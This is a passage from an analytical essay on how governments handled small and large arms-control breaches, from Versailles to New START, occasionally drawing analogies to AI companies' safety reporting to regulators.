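The usual figures are rough estimates of more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year in the early 1980s. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, also said that incidents had become much less frequent. The size of the fall is uncertain because the navies kept most of the details private and captains had some discretion over what to report. Relations between the governments were also improving when they signed the agreement, which might have reduced harassment for a while even without it.

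The agreement worked less well when more was at stake. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships, the Yorktown and the Caron, which were asserting a right of passage through Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. This happened despite nearly sixteen years of mostly good conduct and a missile treaty the two countries had signed two months earlier. In 1989 they settled the dispute by agreeing on a common reading of the law of passage, much as Chayes and Chayes would have recommended.

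Good conduct at sea didn't make the Soviet Union more forthcoming about Zapad-81, but the Soviet Union did later use the same method in other agreements. From 1986 it made similar naval agreements with several other NATO members, and in 1989 it agreed with the United States on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their forces on land and in the air. These agreements all came under Gorbachev, at least fourteen years after the original one, so the navies' good record can't have been the only cause.

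### Declarations about biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspectors. In September 1986, the same month negotiators finished the Stockholm Document, members of the convention agreed to exchange information every year on topics such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. In 1991 they added vaccine plants and past weapons programs to the exchange.

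Fewer than 20 of more than 100 members made a declaration in the first year, 1987. Participation rose slowly and reached half the membership only around 2021. Many governments that don't file have little biological activity to declare or nobody to fill in the forms, so a missing declaration, like a missing report under the Montreal Protocol, is weak evidence of bad intentions.

A completed declaration was weak evidence of innocence. The Soviet Union filed declarations from the first year while running the largest biological weapons program in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Filing revealed very little because nobody had the power to check for omissions. A state with a secret program even had a stronger reason to file than an innocent state with few staff, because failing to file would have drawn attention to it.

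Other governments had suspected the program for years. In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, and the United States concluded that it had come from a Soviet weapons facility. Reagan's 1984 report accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive program. The most detailed evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992 Russia acknowledged the Soviet program. Russia's yearly declarations since then have not satisfactorily shown whether it destroyed the program or converted it to peaceful uses, according to the American assessments that Ford quotes.

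The dates are a problem for both the signal and license versions. The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, so it was already violating the ban on biological weapons when its defence ministry called in the attachés on that Sunday in 1976. Its punctuality was no evidence that it was keeping the larger promise. The weapons program also began years before the incomplete notice of Zapad-81, so tolerance of that small breach can't have led to the program.

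### Who learned what

Mainly specialists learned from the notices of 1976, and they learned more about Soviet politics than about Soviet intentions. American analysts could infer that the foreign ministry wanted credit for openness while the military wanted to disclose as little as possible. The inspections that the Soviet Union allowed in 1987 were more valuable to NATO governments because they showed that Gorbachev could make the military comply with an agreement it disliked. This was good evidence of how the Soviet Union would behave while he was in power, but not of how Russia would behave 25 years later.

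At sea, each navy learned that the other could usually control its captains. The navies kept their reviews private, which probably made it easier to admit mistakes but also meant that a good record could do little to reassure outsiders.

The biological declarations showed which governments were able and willing to submit them. The Soviet declarations left readers who took them at face value worse informed than before. An AI company's report on its own safety tests can mislead in the same way if no outsider can check what the company left out.

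## Small arms control breaches that were tolerated and stayed small

Zapad-81 was one of many small Cold War breaches, or supposed breaches, that other governments tolerated. Several involved nuclear weapons, where a larger breach could have been very dangerous. If tolerating small breaches gives governments license to commit larger ones, these should have led to worse breaches.

### Leaks from underground tests

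The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal as long as they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the tester's borders. But gas and dust can escape through cracks in the rock, or through the tunnel or hole dug for the bomb.

Such leaks were common. *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin and Leith, 2001) reports that only about half of the underground tests at the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, were fully contained, although most of the others released only small amounts of short-lived gas. At the Soviet Arctic site, 28 of 42 tests leaked. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), containment failed in 105 of 723 American tests between 1961 and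 1992. Far fewer leaks seem to have crossed a border in amounts the other side could detect. By the end of 1975, the United States had complained about 22 Soviet tests.

The first serious case came on 15 January 1965, when the Soviet Union used a nuclear explosion to dig a reservoir. Four days later the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that it had detected radioactivity from the test, but too little to expose anyone measurably. It also said that the State Department had asked Moscow for information. Soon afterwards the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained about an American experiment in which engineers had deliberately made a reactor burn itself up. According to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, he said both events might have been accidents.

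After that, the two governments mostly complained in private. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" not to publicize leaks. The agreement mattered more to Washington than to Moscow, because Washington feared that publicity would feed criticism of nuclear testing in general. The Americans also had other things to hide, including a Pentagon program to monitor French atmospheric tests. In 1972 State Department officials worried that the program might violate the treaty, but Henry Kissinger allowed it to continue.

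The worst American leak after 1963 came on 18 December 1970, when a test in Nevada called Baneberry cracked the ground open and sent a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet high. Canada detected fresh debris that probably came from the test. Keeny (1971), in *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau*, noted that Canadian officials raised the matter orally and did not consider it a treaty violation. The Soviet Union also complained orally.

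The Atomic Energy Commission stopped testing for some months to review its precautions, and releases of radioactivity then fell sharply. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989) estimates that American underground tests released 25.3 million curies of radioactivity up to and including Baneberry, and about 54,000 from then until 1988. No foreign government had penalized the United States. The Baneberry accident, which contaminated 86 American workers, probably did more to change American practices than any Soviet protest.

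Soviet leaks continued, and in March 1974 American diplomats complained that they were happening "year after year" (State Department, *Telegram 57208 From the Department of State*, 1974). In 1975 the United States protested three more tests, calling them "inconsistent with the terms" of the treaty but stopping just short of alleging a violation (State Department, *Telegram 301860 From the Department of State*, 1975).

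The Soviet reply, in the State Department's *Telegram 92577 From the Department of State* (1976), denied any breach and complained about two recent American tests. It also relied on a difference between the treaty's English text, which prohibits radioactive "debris" abroad, and its Russian text, which prohibits "fallout". Most of the leaks were legal if gas that drifts across a border without settling is not fallout. Russian scientists cited by Adushkin and Leith accept that the 1965 test broke the rule but deny that any other test at the Kazakh site did.

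The private protests did not stop the leaks, but neither superpower resumed atmospheric testing. This is only modest evidence against the license version, because leaks brought no advantage, and a government that leaked debris by accident was not finding out how much it could get away with. Leaks endangered the tester's own people and could give the other side clues about the bomb's design.

Publicity at home eventually had an effect in the Soviet Union too. After two nuclear tests leaked radiation in 1989, a citizens' movement demanded the closure of the Kazakh test site, and Kazakhstan closed it in 1991.

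### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Because designers cannot predict the size of an explosion exactly, the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Either side could ask for consultations about them.

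They had therefore agreed in advance to tolerate a limited number of small breaches, but the Americans tried to keep the Soviet Union from exploiting this to erode the treaty one small breach at a time. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft instructed officials to testify that the United States would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to evade the treaty. The American ambassador was not to tell Moscow how large an excess would be acceptable.

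Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they were observing it from 1976. American estimates soon put some Soviet tests well above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. From 1981 the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The estimates were probably too high. American seismologists had no instruments near the Soviet explosions, so they estimated the size of each one from how strongly the ground shook thousands of kilometres away. They calibrated these estimates against explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves, while the rock beneath the Soviet sites lets more of it through. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger than a Nevada explosion of the same size.

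American scientists had known about this problem since 1965, when their Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) report in *The Politics of Verification* that in 1977, after the first high readings of Soviet tests, the Air Force's scientific panel agreed to correct for the rock. But it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests.

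Applying only half of a correction can leave a large error, because seismologists use a logarithmic scale. If the full correction would divide a yield estimate by four, half of it would divide the estimate only by two, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would still look like 300.

Even with the right correction for rock, random error in the methods of the 1970s meant that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. About half of all tests exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would therefore appear to break it. Pentagon witnesses argued that this uncertainty would let the Soviet Union test at 300 kilotons undetected. But a test of that size had only about one chance in 40 of producing a reading of 150 or less. If the errors were independent, the chance that two such tests would both produce readings that low would be one in 1,600.

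van der Vink and Paine found that a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit after the best available correction, but by no more than random error would explain. Paine worked for an environmental group, and both authors thought opponents of a complete test ban had exaggerated the uncertainty. But government scientists had similar doubts. Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that in 1987, when he was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, American agencies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. The Central Intelligence Agency thought it had not. Reagan sided with the agencies that thought it had.

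In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists attend one of its nuclear tests and measure the yield on site, using a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The Reagan administration had promoted this method as more accurate. The cable measurements put the American test at between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, but the State Department declared that the test complied. The Soviet news agency Tass reported that distant Soviet instruments, of the kind American officials considered unreliable, had put it at 140.

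In 1990 the Bush administration stopped describing Soviet violations as likely, but still maintained that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. That June the two presidents signed new verification rules, and the Senate approved the treaty in September.

The case is weaker evidence against the license version than it first appears. If the Soviet Union kept to the limit, or exceeded it only slightly and by accident, there was little or no misconduct to tolerate. But the case is a good reason to be careful about punishment, because if the United States had retaliated by testing larger bombs, it would probably have been punishing misconduct that never happened.

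### Complaints behind closed doors

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on strategic arms, known together as SALT I. One froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and the other limited defences against missiles. The two countries created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes. Its delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

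The commission had no judge. Each government examined its own intelligence, usually satellite photographs, and decided whether to raise a complaint. The other side could then explain what it was doing, change it, or deny that the agreement prohibited it. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) finds that such commissions resolve many technical problems but work best when both governments want to avoid a political fight.

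The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) reviews the main American complaints and argues that the US government was too lenient. The Soviet Union had complaints too, above all about shelters that American crews put over missile silos during construction. The shelters blocked Soviet satellites' view of the silos.

| Subject | Explanation | Outcome |
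|---|---|---|
| About 150 new Soviet silos, seen in 1973 | They were launch control centres, which were allowed | The United States closed the matter in early 1977 |
| American shelters over silos, from 1973 | They protected the work from bad weather | The United States made them almost 50% smaller in 1977 |
| 41 old Soviet launchers not dismantled on time, 1976 | The Soviet Union admitted the delay before the Americans raised it | It finished the work and held back new missile submarines until then |
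| The SS-19, a much larger Soviet missile, from 1975 | The Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition of a "heavy" missile | It kept the missile, and negotiators drafted an agreed definition for SALT II |

The new silos looked like missile silos, with similar doors and suspension equipment. But even the Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that the Soviet Union would secretly install 150 extra missiles, since the United States was certain to notice. The late dismantling was the only admitted breach, and it wasn't entirely tolerated, because the Soviet Union had to agree that no more missile submarines would begin sea trials until it had caught up.

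The SS-19 was the critics' best example. It had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, compared with 69 for the missile it replaced, and it added to the threat against American silos. The agreement limited the size of silos but not of missiles, and silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15%. If both width and depth could grow by 15%, a silo's volume could grow by 52%, which left room for a missile 45% larger. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, insisted that only one dimension could grow by that much. But American intelligence did not find that the Soviet Union had enlarged its silos beyond the limit.

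The critics saw this as typical of Moscow, which they said took whatever a vague text allowed and would take more if supervision was lax. They may have been right about Soviet motives, but the biggest Soviet gain in these disputes came from a loophole. A harsher response to late dismantling would not have closed it, though the clearer definition in SALT II might have.

A similar commission later handled disputes under the 1987 missile treaty. Hafemeister reviews six Soviet violations that the American government listed in 1993 and attributes them mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. In one case, the Soviet Union failed to remove two missiles from a base. In another, it moved missiles mounted on their launchers, but changed the practice after the United States complained. It destroyed every missile it had declared. Russia's later breach of the treaty came under a different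 government and in very different circumstances.

### Iran's heavy water

Under its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran could hold no more than 130 metric tons of heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors that are well suited to making plutonium. On 17 February 2016, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found 130.9 tons. A week later they confirmed that Iran had shipped 20 tons abroad. On 8 November they found 130.1 tons, and within a month Iran had sent 11 tons to Oman.

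Iran exceeded the limit of 130 tons of heavy water twice, first by 0.7% and then by less than 0.1%. It could argue that neither was a breach, because the deal described 130 tons as an estimate of Iran's needs and required it to make any surplus available for export. The extra heavy water had little military value, since Iran had already removed the core of its heavy-water reactor and filled it with concrete. The other parties complained but imposed no penalty.

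Inspectors continued to find Iran within the deal's main limits for more than two years. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began restoring sanctions. A year later Iran announced that it would stop observing some of its commitments. In July 2019 it exceeded the limit on its stock of enriched uranium, then the 3.67% limit on enrichment. By November it was enriching uranium at an underground site where the deal prohibited this, and its stock of heavy water had reached 131.5 tons. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, not far from the roughly 90% used in weapons.

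Iran's later breaches did grow, much like the steps of Schelling's child wading into the water. Britain, France and Germany protested for years but did not bring back United Nations sanctions until September 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Their patience may have made some of the later breaches easier.

It is much harder to blame Iran's later breaches on the tolerance shown in 2016. Iran announced them openly, presented them as a response to the American withdrawal and said it would reverse them if it got sanctions relief. By then it was already losing most of the benefits the deal had promised for compliance, so it had less to lose by breaching. Incentives explain the timing better than the idea that tolerating small breaches encourages larger ones.

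### Why the breaches stayed small

Most of these breaches were accidental or open to dispute, and few would have brought much military advantage. A government might have gained from a hidden missile force or a long series of oversized tests, but a leak or an extra ton of heavy water was no real step towards either. The cases are therefore evidence that tolerance alone is not enough to turn a small breach into a large one. They are weak evidence about how a government would behave if it already wanted to go further and was waiting to see whether anyone objected.

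Governments that tolerated a breach usually still complained about it and often asked for a correction, so the violator knew that somebody was watching. This is roughly what the managerial school recommends. Privacy made it easier to admit a mistake, as it did between the two navies, and the Soviet Union admitted one over its old launchers. But privacy also spared governments public pressure, which may be one reason Soviet leaks went on for so long.

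The superpowers also had reason to be lenient with each other over leaks because both were at fault. When Washington let a Soviet leak pass, Moscow could attribute this to America's own leaks rather than to weakness. The lesson a violator draws from tolerance probably depends on why it thinks the breach was tolerated. An AI company that hears nothing about a late safety report might conclude that the regulator considers a short delay trivial, or that nobody at the regulator reads the reports. The second conclusion is more likely to encourage further breaches.

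### Whether Moscow learned that cheating was safe

Reagan and his allies judged the same history more harshly. In a message to Congress published by the Reagan Library (1985), he insisted on strict compliance with every provision and warned that accepting anything less would undermine arms control. By then the American list of suspected Soviet violations had grown well beyond the technical disputes of the 1970s to include suspected breaches of treaties on chemical and biological weapons (Reagan's 1984 message, Reagan Library). The critics blamed years of quiet diplomacy for this growth.

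Some items on the list do not fit that story. The Soviet biological weapons program was under way before the commission settled its first dispute, and the charge about oversized nuclear tests was probably mistaken. But the critics were right about the radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union built it in a prohibited location because it was convenient, apparently without much fear of the consequences.

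The critics' argument also influenced later policy. For years American officials had mainly asked whether they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. In 1992, Hafemeister notes, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. Under that standard, a government could still tolerate a small breach but would have to keep track of how many occurred.

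## Arms control violations that grew, and one that was reversed

The breaches by Germany, North Korea and Russia grew. Unlike most of the violators whose breaches stayed small, these countries broke promises that barred them from having weapons they wanted. Critics of weak enforcement rely heavily on cases like these. The Reagan administration stated the license version as government policy in December 1985, when it told Congress that even militarily trivial violations could become "precedents for future, more threatening violations" if nobody acted on them.

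The violator may instead have decided on the larger breach before anyone tolerated the smaller one. The order of events helps separate the two explanations, although a government that has already decided to cheat may still move faster once it sees that nobody will stop it.

### Iklé's question

In January 1961, the main proposal in arms control was a ban on nuclear tests, and governments were arguing about how to detect violations. That month the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?" He argued that detection alone does not deter violations, because a violator may expect to discourage the other side from reacting, or to evade or absorb the reaction. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, summarizes this argument and compares it with forty years of practice.

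In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study from a year earlier, Iklé (1960) considered four possible consequences of getting caught. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might respond politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or take military measures that went further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, since the public soon forgets. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and would be hard to keep up.

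He also doubted that restoring the old situation would deter anyone. The violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and gets 0, the same as without a treaty, if it is caught. Even with a 90% chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average. A state that gets nothing from the treaty will cheat unless it expects a penalty of more than about 1.1 when caught. But a state for which the treaty is worth more than 1 will comply, because it would lose the treaty if caught. So the threat to abandon an agreement should deter states that value it, but not those that were pushed into it or have come to regret it.

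Penalties that go further burden the country that imposes them. Iklé wrote that it must be ready for a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and accepting the risk of a faster arms race. It may also value other policies more than punishing a past violation. Senator Malcolm Wallop argued in a 1983 article that politicians who have staked their reputations on an agreement fear the damage if the public sees it fail, and that a leader who declares a violation must then propose a new policy to make up for it. The national security adviser sent the article to Reagan, and it is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983).

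### Germany under Versailles

The Allies wrote the Treaty of Versailles without German participation, and Germany signed it in June 1919. The treaty cut the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, heavy artillery, submarines and military aircraft, and abolished the general staff. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany at any time. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes in detail what followed. Its publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, is an American think tank with hawkish views on arms control.

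The German army worked to evade the treaty from the start. It rebuilt the general staff at once under the name "Troops Office", and its liaison officers, who were supposed to help the inspectors, made sure that factories nearly always knew about surprise visits in advance. From 1925, designers at Krupp, the arms manufacturer, developed tanks that they called light, medium and heavy tractors. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union. German-owned companies also made weapons abroad, which the treaty did not prohibit. These efforts had little military effect at the time, but they laid the foundation for the rearmament of the 1930s.

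The Allies knew about many of Germany's violations. In 1920 and 1921 they threatened to occupy more German territory, and each time Germany met most of their demands. In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany was still breaking the treaty, including by rebuilding the general staff and secretly training volunteers. But Britain thought the terms too harsh and wanted a stable Germany, and France was unwilling to act alone. In October 1925 all three countries signed the Locarno Pact, which was meant to settle their disputes over security in western Europe. Allied troops left the northern Rhineland a few months later with the disarmament disputes unresolved. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described the violations at length in the German parliament. The Allies disbanded the inspection commissions the following month anyway and handed the job to the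 League of Nations, which took no action.

Krupp then moved its secret design bureau back to its main works in Essen, and production of banned weapons began to speed up. The army had wanted to rearm since 1919, so that wish can't have come from Allied leniency. But it was more careful while occupation was a real risk. The incentives view predicts this whether or not the army learned anything from earlier leniency.

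For two years after coming to power in January 1933, Hitler greatly expanded rearmament but kept it secret. Krupp was due to deliver 750 tanks by March 1935. The events that followed fit the license version better than any others in the history of arms control.

| Date | German step | Allied response |
|---|---|---|
| February 1935 | Secret rearmament continues | Britain and France offer a new treaty with equal limits |
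| March 1935 | Hitler renounces the limits and announces an army of 500,000 men and an air force | Protests, and a promise with Italy to oppose further changes |
| June 1935 | Germany negotiates over its navy | Britain agrees to a German fleet 35% the size of its own, including submarines |
| March 1936 | Troops enter the demilitarized Rhineland | Protests, and Britain refers the matter to the League |

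Hitler's generals expected the much stronger French army to respond in the Rhineland. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that the German troops would probably have withdrawn quickly if it had. Hitler was gambling, and the weak reaction to his announcement a year earlier must have made the gamble look safer. He had also learned from the Anglo-German Naval Agreement that Britain would accept a violation and bargain over its size.

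Even here, tolerance affected how quickly and openly Germany rearmed more than whether it did. The German government had also changed. Koch and colleagues think that a democratic government, however nationalistic, would probably not have dared to reject the treaty so openly. Someone who had studied the army's evasions in 1926 could have predicted that it would use any chance to rearm, but not that Hitler would come to power and provide that chance.

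Stricter enforcement in the 1920s would have been dangerous too. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 because Germany had fallen behind on reparations, Germany shut out their inspectors for most of the year. Britain reasonably feared that a long occupation would bring extremists to power, though the extremists it had in mind were communists.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union made this a condition of supplying power reactors. The treaty gave it 18 months to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It signed the inspection agreement only in January 1992, about four and a half years late, after the United States had decided to withdraw its nuclear weapons from South Korea.

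Missing that deadline breached a fairly low-stakes commitment and by itself revealed little, since dozens of states with nothing to inspect were also late. But North Korea's delay mattered because it had a reactor that could produce plutonium. Its false declaration in 1992 was much stronger evidence. Inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

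The initial reaction was muted. The dispute became a crisis when the agency demanded a special inspection and North Korea refused, then announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, one day before it was to take effect. The United States considered military action, but in October 1994 the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants and eventually dismantle them. In return it would get fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making weapons.

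The Agreed Framework let North Korea put off full compliance with inspections until the reactor project was largely finished. In effect, the United States agreed to leave the 1992 discrepancy unresolved for years in exchange for a freeze that inspectors could check. It is hard to say whether this was a mistake. Inspectors could confirm the freeze at the main nuclear site, but they couldn't monitor places they didn't know about, and North Korea was secretly working on enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb.

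In October 2002 North Korea privately admitted the enrichment program to an American delegation, then denied it for years. The United States and its partners stopped supplying fuel oil that December. North Korea restarted the frozen plants, expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. It claimed it didn't have to give the usual three months' notice because it had already given notice in 1993. Some American officials and outside experts thought the enrichment work was rudimentary and blamed Washington for ending a useful deal. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a plant with 2,000 centrifuges. The plant proved that the program was serious by then, but it didn't show how far the program had got in 2002.

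In September 2005, North Korea again promised to give up its nuclear weapons. That same month, the United States froze about $25 million of North Korean money at a bank in Macao. In July 2006, North Korea launched seven ballistic missiles, and the United Nations Security Council imposed its first sanctions on the country. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon that October.

Koch and colleagues believe that repeated American concessions taught North Korea it had little to fear. Their best evidence is that North Korea tested a second weapon in 2009, after the United States had returned the frozen money in 2007 and removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. But before the first test, the United States had already cut off the oil and frozen the money, and the Security Council had imposed sanctions. A simple version of the license explanation is hard to reconcile with penalties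 that came before the largest breach.

Punishment may have made matters worse in 2002 by giving North Korea a reason to restart plants it had kept frozen for eight years. Or it may have been too weak to sway a government that wanted the bomb so badly. In a more hopeful period, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci made an argument like Roberts's, crediting sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to the 1994 agreement. Koch and colleagues think that only a credible threat of attack or the loss of Chinese support might have changed North Korea's mind, and nobody fully tested either.

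The signal version fits North Korea's record better. North Korea resisted inspection from the beginning and lied in its first declaration, so a cautious observer in 1993 would have had good reason to expect that behavior to continue. The country went on hiding things under every later agreement.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In December 1993, Russia refused to let American inspectors use all their procedures on a training missile leaving a factory at Votkinsk. The dispute was small, and the two sides eventually settled on more limited imaging. Mark Schneider (2026), in *The INF Treaty and New START*, lists it as an early step in decades of Russian deceit. But the first tests of the 9M729 came fifteen years later, and nothing suggests that the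 dispute led to them.

Russia had a more obvious motive. It thought its security was getting worse in the early 2000s, and by 2004, according to Ford, it was openly seeking to end or change the treaty. In 2007 the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, called the treaty a "Cold War relic", and President Putin threatened to leave it. By then Russia had probably begun to develop the 9M729, a cruise missile that the treaty prohibited, and it started flight tests in 2008.

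American officials first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in 2014. Russia denied this. In the following year the Obama administration considered economic and military responses but took none publicly. Russia finished developing the missile, put it into full production and deployed several battalions. In 2018 the Trump administration declared a material breach, a violation serious enough to release the other side from its obligations. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

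Bill Schneider wrote in *Arms Control*, a 2014 article for the Hudson Institute (another hawkish think tank), that Russia had tested the missile in 2007 and deployed it in 2009. If so, the United States had tolerated a deployed missile for about five years. But Mark Schneider, writing the same year, thought the missile in question was a different one, the R-500, and according to the later official account, deployment came after 2014. Bill Schneider probably had the R-500 in mind too.

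Both men offer a persuasive reason why Russia cheated instead of withdrawing. Leaving openly would have drawn criticism and freed the United States to build similar missiles, while cheating let Russia have the missile with the United States still bound. Russia would have had this incentive whether or not Washington had overlooked earlier violations. The weak response after 2014 may have made deployment easier, but Russia had spent years and a lot of money on the missile by then and would probably have deployed it anyway.

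The United States eventually responded by withdrawing from the treaty, the kind of penalty that Iklé had expected to fail. The withdrawal freed both countries from the limits, which Russia had wanted to be rid of for fifteen years.

The breach did not immediately stop the two countries from cooperating on other weapons. In 2018 the Trump administration argued that signing new agreements with a serial violator would show that violations had no consequences. Yet in February 2021 the Biden administration extended New START for five years. American reports had found Russia in compliance with that treaty as late as 2020.

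Russia's record under New START now looks worse. In 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, and in 2026 the US State Department reported that Russia had probably exceeded the treaty's limits more than once in the previous few years. Inspections had stopped in March 2020, which made cheating easier to do and harder to prove. Relations had also collapsed over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An observer could have predicted trouble from the 9M729, but also from the state of relations alone.

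New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that the two countries had no nuclear arms treaty in force and had not begun talks on a replacement. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed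 on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

The United States turned down a later agreement with a violator, as the spread version would predict. But it gave China, which had never been a party to New START, as its reason, and it is hard to know how much Russia's record contributed.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. Either side could have stockpiled interceptors in secret, but a large radar takes five to seven years to build and is almost impossible to hide from satellites. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, where they would be less useful for directing a national defence.

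In July 1983 American intelligence discovered a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings would be about 270 feet tall.

Former Soviet officials later said the leadership had chosen the site to save money, because a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, stood on permafrost and was hard to reach. They also said the government knew the radar would break the treaty and expected the Americans to find it soon but treat it as a technicality. By 1979, when the leadership reportedly made the decision, the two governments had spent several years settling disputes quietly in the Standing Consultative Commission. It is plausible that this experience made Moscow more confident, which would support the license version. But the officials first gave permafrost and money as reasons,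 and some at the Pentagon didn't believe them, thinking instead that the Soviet Union had picked the site because it was well placed to direct missile defences.

The Soviet Union first claimed that the radar was for tracking satellites. Few people believed this, because the radar pointed towards the horizon and a tracking radar would point upward. From 1985 Soviet leaders tried to bargain, offering first to stop building it if the United States stopped modernizing radars in Greenland and Britain, later to remove its equipment if the United States promised not to leave the treaty, and finally to turn it into an international space centre. The Americans refused each time and insisted that the Soviet Union tear it down.

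They were less consistent about the consequences. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later he signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For long-range weapons, his government kept the condition, saying in August 1988 that it could not conclude the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) while the radar existed. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar unconditionally, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that it was a clear violation. The first Bush administration relaxed the condition a little, agreeing to sign START if the demolition was making reasonable progress. It signed the treaty in July 1991. By early 1993 demolition had reduced the taller building from 19 storeys to five.

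A 1990 US compliance report attributed this result to the government's "uncompromising demand". Koch and colleagues largely agree, but they note that the United States never imposed a penalty specifically for the radar. They also accept that the Soviet Union might have held out longer under another leader, since Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending. But he had been in power for four and a half years before he gave way, so a change of leader was not enough by itself. American persistence probably mattered, because it made the radar an obstacle to better relations with the West, which he wanted more than the radar.

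It also helped that he wasn't giving up much. Three members of Congress who visited in 1987 thought the radar was poorly suited to directing missile defences, and America's NATO allies accepted that it was illegal but doubted that it was part of a plan to defend the whole country. If they were right, the Soviet Union lost only an expensive radar and some early warning, whereas Kim Jong Il would have had to give up what he apparently regarded as a guarantee of his survival. The success of pressure on the Soviet Union is therefore weak evidence that similar pressure would have worked on North Korea.

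### Who gets punished

Members of the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have generally responded to small breaches with consultation and help, even where the treaty allowed a harsher response. In 2004, South Korea told inspectors that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council, as it had in 1991 with Iraq, which had a large secret weapons program.

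Who the violator is matters at least as much. The permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions against themselves and their allies, and have largely escaped punishment. Russia has used its veto to protect Syria from the consequences of using chemical weapons, and China blocked the Council from considering whether North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty was legal.

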